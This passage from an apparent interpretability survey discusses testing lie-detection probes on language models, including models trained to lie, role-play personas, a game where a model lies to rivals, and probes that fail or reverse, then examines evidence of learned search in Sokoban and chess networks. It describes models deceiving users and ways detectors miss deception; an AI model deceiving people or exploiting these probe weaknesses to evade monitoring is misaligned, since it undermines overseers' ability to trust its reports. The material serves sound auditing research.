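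Cooney and colleagues worried that models trained to lie, which researchers use to test detectors, might have learned the false answer as a reflex, without representing it as false. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief and whose answers contradict it. Three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

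Too little training data explains that drop better than an absent belief does, since the models had written the belief down. Hollinsworth and colleagues later did much better on seven models of this kind, with probes trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In a different test, on sabotage by AI agents, their probes were still improving when the training data ran out. Variety alone may not be enough. Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and it was not the best choice for any dataset, but they used only 1,000 examples.

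Other explanations don't depend on how the network represents the truth. The training responses are often text that the model didn't write, and the model's activations may differ when it writes its own. Some test labels may be wrong, if the model believes what the experimenters count as a lie. And "lie" may be too broad a category, since hiding a fact and inventing one may have little in common inside a network.

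To tell a missing belief from a bad probe, an auditor needs a model that gives wrong answers without knowing the right ones. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to build one from GPT-2, a small early language model. One copy learned correct answers, plus wrong answers to give after a trigger word. Another copy learned only the wrong answers, which makes it close to a direct mapping from question to answer. The activations behind wrong answers were more complex by one measure in the copy that knew the correct answers, with more than twice as much of their variation outside the eight strongest directions.

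The design is good, but the experiment can't settle the question. The trigger word appeared only in the first copy's prompts, so it alone might account for the difference. The second copy may also have kept some correct answers from its original training. A stronger version would put the trigger word in both sets of prompts and use invented facts, so that the second copy could never have learned the truth.

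## Checking whether a lie detector reads a belief

A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, so a lie detector needs a belief to compare the statement with. A probe can score well at separating lies from honest answers by detecting that belief, or by detecting something else that accompanied lying in its training examples. To tell which, an auditor has to decide what would make an internal state a belief and then check whether the state the probe detects qualifies.

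### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal representation that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They argue that critics who deny that a language model can have beliefs because it only predicts text are confusing a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and they came to track the truth along the way. Whether language models also track the truth is an open question, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for answering it, each of which a model can meet to some degree.

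Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions the model should know the answer to. An auditor can test this with settled facts. But on settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists, so a probe that detects one of those properties instead would score just as well.

Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be consistent with each other. The probabilities for a sentence and its negation should add up to one, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same probability as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The auditor can run this test without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to one.

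Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects. An auditor can check this by training a probe on sentences about cities and testing it on arithmetic. If the direction that means "true" for cities means "false" for plants, that counts as two methods. The standard is partly practical, because an auditor wants to read beliefs on subjects where nobody has labels, and can do so only if the probe works on subjects it wasn't trained on.

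The use standard requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. The auditor pushes the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. This is the hardest standard to test, because behaviour depends on more than beliefs. True beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, but those models produce different outputs.

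The three cases differ in which standards they can meet:

| | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit inference | Yes, once the network computes the value | Yes, if the stored information is consistent | Only if the auditor knows where to look | Yes |
| Represented latent variable | Yes | Possible, not automatic | Only if different facts share a format | Yes |
| Direct mapping | Only through the probe's own shortcut | Only through the probe's own shortcut | Unlikely | No |

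A network might represent the diamond and the alarm with separate variables in unrelated formats, so that no single probe could read both. Under explicit inference, the network might also compute D (the diamond is there) at a different layer for each question. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this, since a decoding method that read from the right place for each kind of sentence would still be uniform. A direct mapping can seem to meet every standard except use, because the probe's own shortcut can be accurate and coherent.

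### Searching for truth through coherence alone

An influential early method relied on a single standard. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows without giving the probe any answers, since people's labels may be wrong on the questions that matter most. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". It records the activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't just read the last word. Finally, it looks for a linear probe $p$ that minimizes the average of

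$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrong answers. This seriously affected only one model, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to have found knowledge in the model that its answers didn't reflect.

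However, any assignment of "yes" or "no" to the questions can satisfy the formula. If $f(q)$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, then setting $p(x^+)=f(q)$ and $p(x^-)=1-f(q)$ makes both terms zero. This works for the true answers, the answers most Westerners would give, and answers chosen by coin toss. A linear probe can't produce every such assignment from the activations, so the result depends on which one is easiest to read there. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies CCS's assumption that knowledge is the most salient feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is gone. In the vault example, "a person watching the video would believe the diamond is there" is as coherent as "the diamond is there", so we can't rely on CCS to find a direct translator rather than a human simulator.

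Levinstein and Herrmann made this argument in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and supported it with experiments. They tested CCS and a probe by Azaria and Mitchell that relied on accuracy alone, and found that neither handled negation well. Azaria and Mitchell had used sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, adding negated sentences reduced their probe's accuracy from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The conceptual objection applies even if language models have beliefs, since a method can miss them.

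### Whose belief counts in role-play

A model playing an ancient astronomer may write that the Sun goes round the Earth. If the character believes this and the model doesn't, whether the sentence is a lie depends partly on whether playing the character changes what the model represents as true.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) with 15 personas, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. For each persona, they collected false claims the person would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and false claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They then turned Llama 3.3 70B into each persona by several methods. The simplest was a prompt. Another was fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. A longer procedure, Open Character Training, also trained the model on its own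 descriptions of itself as the character.

For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material makes it misbehave more widely. The material here was bad medical advice. They applied a truth probe to each model, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, then either challenged the model ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked it a question whose answer depended on the claim.

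| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models gave the persona's identity 98% of the time but mostly dropped its false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. They defended 65% of claims that were both true and believed at the time. This is expected if the model still represents the character's errors as false, and it is better evidence than the probe alone. The pattern also held loosely across individual claims, with the model defending about 7% of those that scored one standard deviation below the average on the probe and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

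The probe results don't always match the behaviour, however. Open Character Training produced slightly more defending than emergent misalignment did, but less than half the shift on the probe. The last row also covers different claims, and its probe figure comes from denials and endorsements of historical atrocities, where the shift was largest.

Sturgeon and colleagues gave the models ready-made claims. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* instead uses 8,916 responses that three models wrote, half of them in the voice of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It defines a model's default belief as what the ordinary helpful assistant consistently asserts when it has no incentive to lie. The experimenters sampled five answers to each question to check for consistency and kept only questions that the assistant got right. Under this definition, a character's falsehood counts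 as a lie even if the character believes it, because it can still mislead a reader.

This definition gives clear labels, but it concerns what a model says. A lookup table that always gave the same answers would have default beliefs too. An assistant that misstated a fact in every ordinary conversation would count as believing the misstatement. Cooney and colleagues instead identified their lying models' beliefs from the models' written reasoning and checked that these beliefs carried over to other tasks. That is stronger evidence of a belief, but it favours beliefs that a model writes down. A judge that read the reasoning achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models, and Cooney and colleagues attribute part of its success to selecting beliefs in this way.

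Most of the older probes in the stress test separated the characters' falsehoods from the assistant's true answers fairly well. But the prompt alone was enough to do that, since only the false answers came with a character. The experimenters therefore placed both answers after the same character's prompt, so that the flat-earther sometimes says the Earth is round. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one obeyed it: asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gave either "(13)" or "[11]". These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the older probes and a new one:

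| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" after each answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe, including forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

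The older probes had apparently learned something close to "this answer does what the prompt asked", which usually goes with honesty. The new probe's training data included questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, so obedience and truth no longer went together. Its perfect score on the instruction test isn't surprising, since the experimenters designed the training for it. The 0.976 is more impressive because the training contained no such characters. Other confusions probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the instruction test and two similar tests, but scored only 0.171 on answers under the same character's prompt.

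### Probes that rank the truth backwards

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe's AUROC can fall far below 0.5 while the truth is still there to read, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to hide what it knows. In a small game, the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so the probe can't succeed by reading the output letter.

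Suppose the auditor trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The true value and the answer the game calls for are then identical, as they were in Alice's prompts for the quirky models, so the labels fit both. With rivals, the two are always opposite. On those trials, the same scores must satisfy

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}+\text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}}=1.$$

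Jayabahu used rewards to train the language model Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals on every test trial. In the final layer, the probe trained on trials with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth across three training runs, so it detected the required answer almost perfectly. Probes trained on trials with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

The second kind of probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels. It does show that the truth was still linearly readable. Jayabahu claims only that the truth can be decoded, not that the model believes or uses it. The prompt states the secret value, so the probe may just be reading a copy of it.

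When the model had to infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues, a probe trained on both roles was at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which counts against simple copying. However, none of the models Jayabahu tested lied reliably in this version of the game.

Steering tests more directly whether a network uses the value that a probe can decode. A model that reliably gives rivals the opposite of the secret value must be using that value somewhere. But when Jayabahu added the better truth probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations, at most two of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a Gemma that was only following an instruction to deceive, the direction from the probe trained on allies moved the answers more than the better truth probe's direction did. A larger push made 57% of the tested answers truthful in another model, Qwen2.5 14B, but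 because the same push was added on every trial, it may only have favoured one answer over the other, whichever was true. The network may therefore keep one copy of the value that a probe can read and use a different copy to produce its answers.

Comparisons between prompts have a similar problem. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 differently worded instructions about rivals. When he refitted the probe for each wording, the AUROC for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some wordings had reversed the model's beliefs. A single probe, fitted on another wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the apparent change came from refitting. A frozen probe can still fail, however. One fitted on prompts that stated the value scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer it.

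### Readings that change during a conversation

A frozen probe can classify the same answer differently as a conversation goes on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell correct from incorrect answers to general questions. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the probe began to rank incorrect answers above correct ones. To make the probe more robust, they included opposite-day examples in its training.

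The sturdier probe still reversed in longer conversations, but only on the topic under discussion. In one test, Gemma read a script, written by another program, in which the model's side went from describing the spiritual power of chakras to calling itself a god. On questions about chakras, the probe ended up favouring the false answers, and the model's own accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero. On general facts, the probe's readings stayed roughly the same, and accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%. A real conversation with Gemma about machine consciousness gave similar results to replaying a script. A story written at the user's request changed the readings much less.

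People revise their beliefs, so a model's belief can change and still count as one. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time. But in a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with each speaker. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits a model playing roles better than one changing its mind. If so, the probe tracks what is true for the current speaker, and an auditor who wants the model's own view needs a different probe.

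This is hard to reconcile with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that light role-play hardly changes the truth probe's readings. They got similar results when they moved the claims into the model's own turn, so the position of the claims probably doesn't explain the difference. The length of the conversations or the choice of model may explain it, but nobody has yet run both tests on the same model and topics.

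The effect of an intervention can also change with the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction along which intervening made Gemma more inclined to answer "yes" in an empty conversation. The same intervention made it more inclined to answer "no" after the chakras conversation, but had its usual effect in the conversation about consciousness. A successful test in one long conversation therefore doesn't guarantee the same effect in another.

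In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked four signs of confidence through the same conversations: the confidence a model states, the probability it gives to the wording of its answer, the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true, and the score of a probe trained to predict whether its first answers were correct and then frozen. In Qwen2.5 7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy was rising. The probability of the wording often rose on the same turns. The probe's score rose, as it should, when the model switched to the right answer, but it also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer. The score seemed to track whether the model was sticking to an answer.

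Tran concludes that the four signs can't all measure a single confidence. They could still all reflect one belief, each distorted in a different way. The result for the probe has some support from Llama 3 8B, but it didn't hold on new questions in four other models. Smolin and Wilder found that one number predicted a strong model's answers to many separate prompts, so the signs may also disagree less in more capable models.

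The same conversations show how easily a change of answer can look like a change of belief. Repeating the question for several more turns corrected two of the 81 wrong answers that remained after one repetition. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75 to 95%, depending on the wording. But supplying a plausible wrong answer also turned many right answers into wrong ones. The models often copied the user's words exactly, which they could do without having any belief about the answer.

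### A choice that starts with the question

Another difficulty is telling when a model made a choice. Suppose a user playing a guessing game asks a model to think of a secret object. The model replies "Done", answers some questions, and then names a piano. The user might infer that it had the piano in mind all along. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses the term "deferred commitment" for this kind of inference, which treats a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it.

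The supposition can be wrong because an ordinary language model's state depends only on its weights and the text so far. Every run in which the model has replied "Done" to the same prompt is therefore in the same state. If one run later names a piano and another a hammer after identical questions and answers, the difference must come from the random sampling of the last answer, not from different objects stored earlier.

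Shkolnikov tested this with ten numbered options in two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the models had only an instruction to choose secretly, their later reports were spread across the options. When the text stated that the secret choice was number 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Repeated questioning produced drifting answers in the first condition and almost none in the second. The models could therefore keep a secret, but only once there was one to keep. (A model that reasons privately before replying could write its choice there, and then the choice would be part of the text.)

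If the model hadn't chosen a secret object by "Done", changing its answer later isn't a lie about an earlier choice, and a probe applied during the final question can't show what it had in mind at "Done". A "Did you lie?" probe has a similar weakness, because the question may prompt the network to form a judgment it didn't have when it answered. Deferred commitment could also explain Mythos 5's shifting answers about whether the software maintainer was real, since the model may have decided afresh each time someone asked.

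Nothing in the guessing game's text determines the secret object, but in the vault case, the description of a plan determines how likely the diamond is to be there. A network that does explicit inference might not compute that probability until asked, even if it has all the information it needs. We could then say that it had the information, but not that its earlier answer contradicted a belief it held at the time.

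An auditor can look for a commitment before the answer appears. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had the small language model Qwen3 4B write a few lines of working before giving a verdict, for example on whether a sum was even. At every point $t$ they computed

$$\delta_t=\log P(\text{yes}\mid \text{text so far})-\log P(\text{no}\mid \text{text so far}),$$

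where each probability covers the complete wordings of that verdict. They date the commitment to the first point where the favoured answer is the eventual one, $|\delta_t|$ is at least 2 (about 88% confidence), and the preference doesn't switch again before the verdict appears. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict.

The measurement shows that an answer can be settled before it is visible, but in eight cases the model settled early on a wrong verdict. Scoring the two verdicts at each point also forces a choice between endings the model might not yet have represented. A linear readout could recover $\delta_t$ from the activations without forcing that choice, but it worked less well when the wording of the task changed, so it falls short on uniformity. Intervening on the activations shifted $\delta_t$ but didn't reliably change the verdict.

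### From a decoded value to a belief

An auditor checking a lie detector can start by decoding the fact before asking the model about it. The training examples should include cases where the truth differs from what the model was told to say, what text is most likely, and what the character thinks. A classifier trained only on the text shows how much the probe could have learned without the network. The auditor then freezes the probe and tests it on new subjects, new characters and long conversations. If the probe reads a belief, its output can change with new evidence but shouldn't reverse just because the speaker has changed.

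The next step is to intervene on the representation and check more than one output. In the vault example, suppose a network represents D and the auditor sets D to "gone". The camera can then show a diamond only if someone has tampered with the camera. The forecast that it shows a diamond should fall from 0.951 to 0.02 under plan A, where tampering is unlikely, but only to 0.95 under plan B, where tampering is likely. The forecast that the scale registers the diamond's weight should fall to zero under both plans. A direction that merely makes "diamond on camera" less likely would lower the camera forecast under both plans. Very few accidental features would produce the right pattern across all four forecasts.

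The equivalent test in a language model is to change one decoded value and see whether the model's answer, advice and plans all change to match. Seeing them agree without changing the value is weaker evidence.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The probe works in one setting but fails or reverses in others | It found something that goes with truth in that setting. The network may still have a belief that the probe missed. |
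| The probe works in every setting tested, but interventions have no effect | The information is present. The network may use another copy or none. |
| An intervention changes one answer but leaves related ones alone | The direction influences that answer, perhaps through a separate shortcut. |
| An intervention changes several behaviours as the belief predicts | The network has a value that works as a belief in the settings tested. |
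| The value becomes readable only after a question | The network may have inferred or chosen it then. There is no evidence of an earlier belief. |
| No probe works, and related answers don't change together | A direct mapping is a reasonable guess, but a better probe could overturn it. |

Only the fourth result justifies calling a contradictory statement a lie on internal evidence, and the auditor still has to show that the value was present when the model made the statement. The role-play and conversation studies each cover part of the procedure. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the probe with two kinds of behaviour but didn't intervene on the value. Jayabahu did intervene, but the only behaviour in the game was a one-letter answer. Lampinen and colleagues' main probe read activations after the model already had an answer, so they steered a different representation.

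The main practical obstacle is finding training examples. To separate truth from the required answer, the auditor needs cases where the model says something the auditor knows is false. If nobody has caught the model lying, the auditor has to use substitutes, such as role-play or instructions to answer wrongly.

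## Searching for an optimizer inside the network

An auditor who knew what a network believes would still not know what it will do with those beliefs. A network that represents a plan as dangerous to the diamond might reject the plan for that reason, or choose it. So the auditor also wants to know whether training has given the network a goal of its own. One way a network could have a goal is by searching for ways to achieve it.

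Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is itself an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through weight settings for ones that do well on a loss or reward, the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its objective the mesa-objective.

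The mesa-objective is whatever goal happened to work in training, and nobody writes it down. In one example from "Risks from Learned Optimization", an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its mesa-objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things. Both goals lead to the same behavior in those mazes, but to different behavior when the agent meets a blue door.

Whether something is an optimizer depends on how it works and not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. The person who designed it did the searching. An auditor therefore has to look inside the network, and the definition gives four things to look for:

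- candidates, meaning internal states that stand for different possible actions or plans;
- an evaluation, which computes how good each candidate is;
- a selection, which lets the best-scoring candidate determine the output;
- a represented objective, which sets the standard for the evaluation.

An auditor cares most about the network's objective, which a causal intervention could reveal. Suppose a network chooses between plans A and B for the vault. The plans tie at 0.951 if its objective is a diamond on camera, but plan A wins by 0.95 to 0.02 if its objective is a safe diamond. If the objective is separable, changing one internal setting would switch the network from one ranking to the other without changing its forecasts.

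### Would training favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons to expect mesa-optimizers. One is that search is compact. A short procedure can find the way through any maze, while listing every turn through one long maze takes a lot of description. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so it might produce a search procedure even if it only ever used one maze.

The other reason is variety. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Suppose a task comes in $N$ forms that each need a different policy, and training can apply $P$ bits in total. Building a network that applies $x$ bits of search whenever it runs uses up $f(x)$ of them. The rest goes into tuning the network's responses to the $N$ forms, so each form gets

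$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits. One more bit of search adds one bit to every form and takes away $f'(x)/N$. If that bit costs training 100 bits, it is a bad bargain with 10 forms, because each loses ten bits of tuning to gain one. With 10,000 forms, each loses only a hundredth of a bit. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this toy model makes questionable simplifications. They also expected any penalty on running time to push the other way, towards heuristics that training works out in advance. But they thought that a network trained to play chess well, without search code around it, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

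*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay written in reply, objects to the argument from compactness. Human programmers like short programs and often don't mind if they are slow. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, with perhaps 50 steps in sequence and little memory for intermediate results. Search would take steps and memory that a good shortcut could use better. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is far too slow to be practical. The essay makes an exception for tasks such as random mazes, which have few regularities for a shortcut to exploit.

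*Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster can't work through a tree of moves in that time and relies on instinct shaped by years of working through such trees. The essay predicts that networks will contain a messy stack of heuristics with some elements of search mixed in. An ordinary network runs each layer once, so to repeat a step of search it needs another copy of that step in a later layer, which wastes space. The essay also predicts that networks trained on mazes or chess won't apply one simple step over and over, as a textbook algorithm would. It adds that the argument would need rethinking for recurrent networks, which reuse their layers.

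Some of this disagreement is about the word "search". The essay on gradient descent calls a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. A critic replied in the comments that search means finding good solutions to a wide range of problems, and that the best searchers, including people, rarely consider many candidates. The critic's definition is closer to what makes an optimizer worrying, since a network that can find ways to achieve almost anything is dangerous however few options it considers. But candidates are easier to look for, and most of the evidence from inside networks is about them.

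### A network that plans in Sokoban

The clearest case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error, with rewards but no planning code. Its three recurrent layers run three times before every move and carry their internal state from one move to the next. Giving the network extra running time, by showing it the opening position ten times before it moves, raises its solve rate by 4.7%.

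The internal state has 96 channels, each a map with one number for every square. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of these, which they call path channels, hold the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box on that square will get pushed to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the plan can send two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

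The network starts a plan by marking a few squares next to each box and each target. It then extends these into paths, one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. It does this with plan extension kernels, which are small grids of weights applied at every square of the board. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

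Pruning uses the same kernels. When a segment runs into a wall, the channel gets a negative number there, and the kernels carry it back along the path. This erases the last few steps and lets another route grow in their place. If two directions compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

In one of several tests of this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute their values from the current picture. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

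They also edited the channels that represent box and agent movements to change the action the agent was about to take. This worked 88.1% of the time. For box movements alone, it worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a trained probe. For agent movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probes had given weight to channels that correlated with the plan but had no causal effect, a weakness lie detectors share.

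To test the pruning, the researchers made the negative numbers at walls positive. In one level, the plan then ran through a wall. Over a larger set of cases, the edit worked 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones, at keeping the neighbouring part of the path from fading.

The account also suggested a fix for larger boards. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans faded before the two ends could meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain the internal state by 1.2 let it solve a 40×40 level. (The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix describing the experiment, the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4.) The kernels evidently store a rule about how a push changes a box's position, and the network can apply that rule on boards it has never seen, which is explicit inference in the terms used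 here.

Of the four parts, the competing path segments are the candidates, the strength of their activations serves as an evaluation, and mutual suppression selects between them. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and compare the path channels to a learned value function, which estimates how good an action is.

The objective is harder to locate. The training reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, so a network that had adopted the reward as its objective should prefer short paths. Taufeeque and colleagues put two unfinished paths into the network's state, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left to complete and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one, so it normally takes short routes only because they connect to the target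 sooner.

So the strength of a path reflects whether it leads to a target, how soon it connects, which walls are nearby and some built-in preferences between directions. It doesn't seem to come from comparing finished plans with a separate standard. The closest thing to a separate objective is a group of channels that mark where the targets are. An auditor could test whether they represent the objective by activating them at an empty square. If the network then planned to push boxes there, with the rest of its planning unchanged, that would be good evidence that they do. Without that evidence, it is fair to say that three of the four parts are present and the fourth is mixed in with them.

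Sokoban is also about as favourable a setting for learned search as one could choose. Its levels are mazes, which even the sceptical essay exempts from its argument, and the network can reuse its layers and store its plan. Search appeared early, with the suppression between directions in place within the first 1% of training, and the same main components turned up in four other training runs. But even in this setting, the account doesn't explain what determines when the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

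### Look-ahead in chess

Chess networks are usually not recurrent, so they have to do all their computation in one pass. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaGo Zero, combines a tree search with a trained network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for information about a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

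The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. They count each side's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's second turn. For each puzzle, they replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing it to whichever unrelated square had the largest effect lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Removing that one connection, out of 4,096 in the head, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

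This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but only along the best line of play. A search also has to compare alternatives, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence that the network does this. In positions where the network was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves, disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the other line. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, which weakened with distance. Some of the same attention heads seemed to handle the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests a general mechanism, but Cruz couldn't say whether it is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

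*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) broke another Leela network down into simpler features and listed the 100 that most influenced each of the network's two top-ranked moves. On average, the two lists shared only 7.05% of their combined features. This could mean the network evaluates several candidate moves in parallel. But the network's design also encourages low overlap, because it computes a move's score from the squares where the move begins and ends.

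In one of their examples, the network's behavior looks very unlike a search. White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. Removing a white pawn that plays no part in the checkmate raised the queen move's probability to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. Even a one-move search would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn.

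In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show that such failures can happen even when the look-ahead works. They read off the move Leela's network would have chosen at each layer and found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output didn't. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these puzzles and got broadly similar results. The network still represented the winning continuation, and that representation still raised the odds of the right move.

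The late layers had overridden it, mostly in favour of quieter moves. These layers tend to favour safe play, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Leela's policy trains on the results of its own tree search, and when they ran that search on the puzzles, it put 93.1% of its effort into the right move on average, so the base objective was not the cause of the failures.

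This makes it doubtful that one represented objective governs the network's choices. Leela's network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the overridden puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. Those ratings require extra passes through the network, so they may not have been available when it chose. Still, the network contained a better standard for judging moves than the one that decided its output. An auditor who found the look-ahead and assumed it determined the move would have mispredicted the network's choice in every overridden puzzle.

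### Strong chess without a search program

Other researchers have tested how well a network can perform by imitating search. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights on 15.3 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a chess engine that searches. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that produced the training data.

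A chess rating can't show whether the network searches internally, so this result doesn't refute the suggestion that good chess requires a learned tree search, though it seems to at first. The playing program also includes ordinary code that lists every legal move, uses the network to score each one and plays the move with the highest score. The network therefore supplies only the evaluation.

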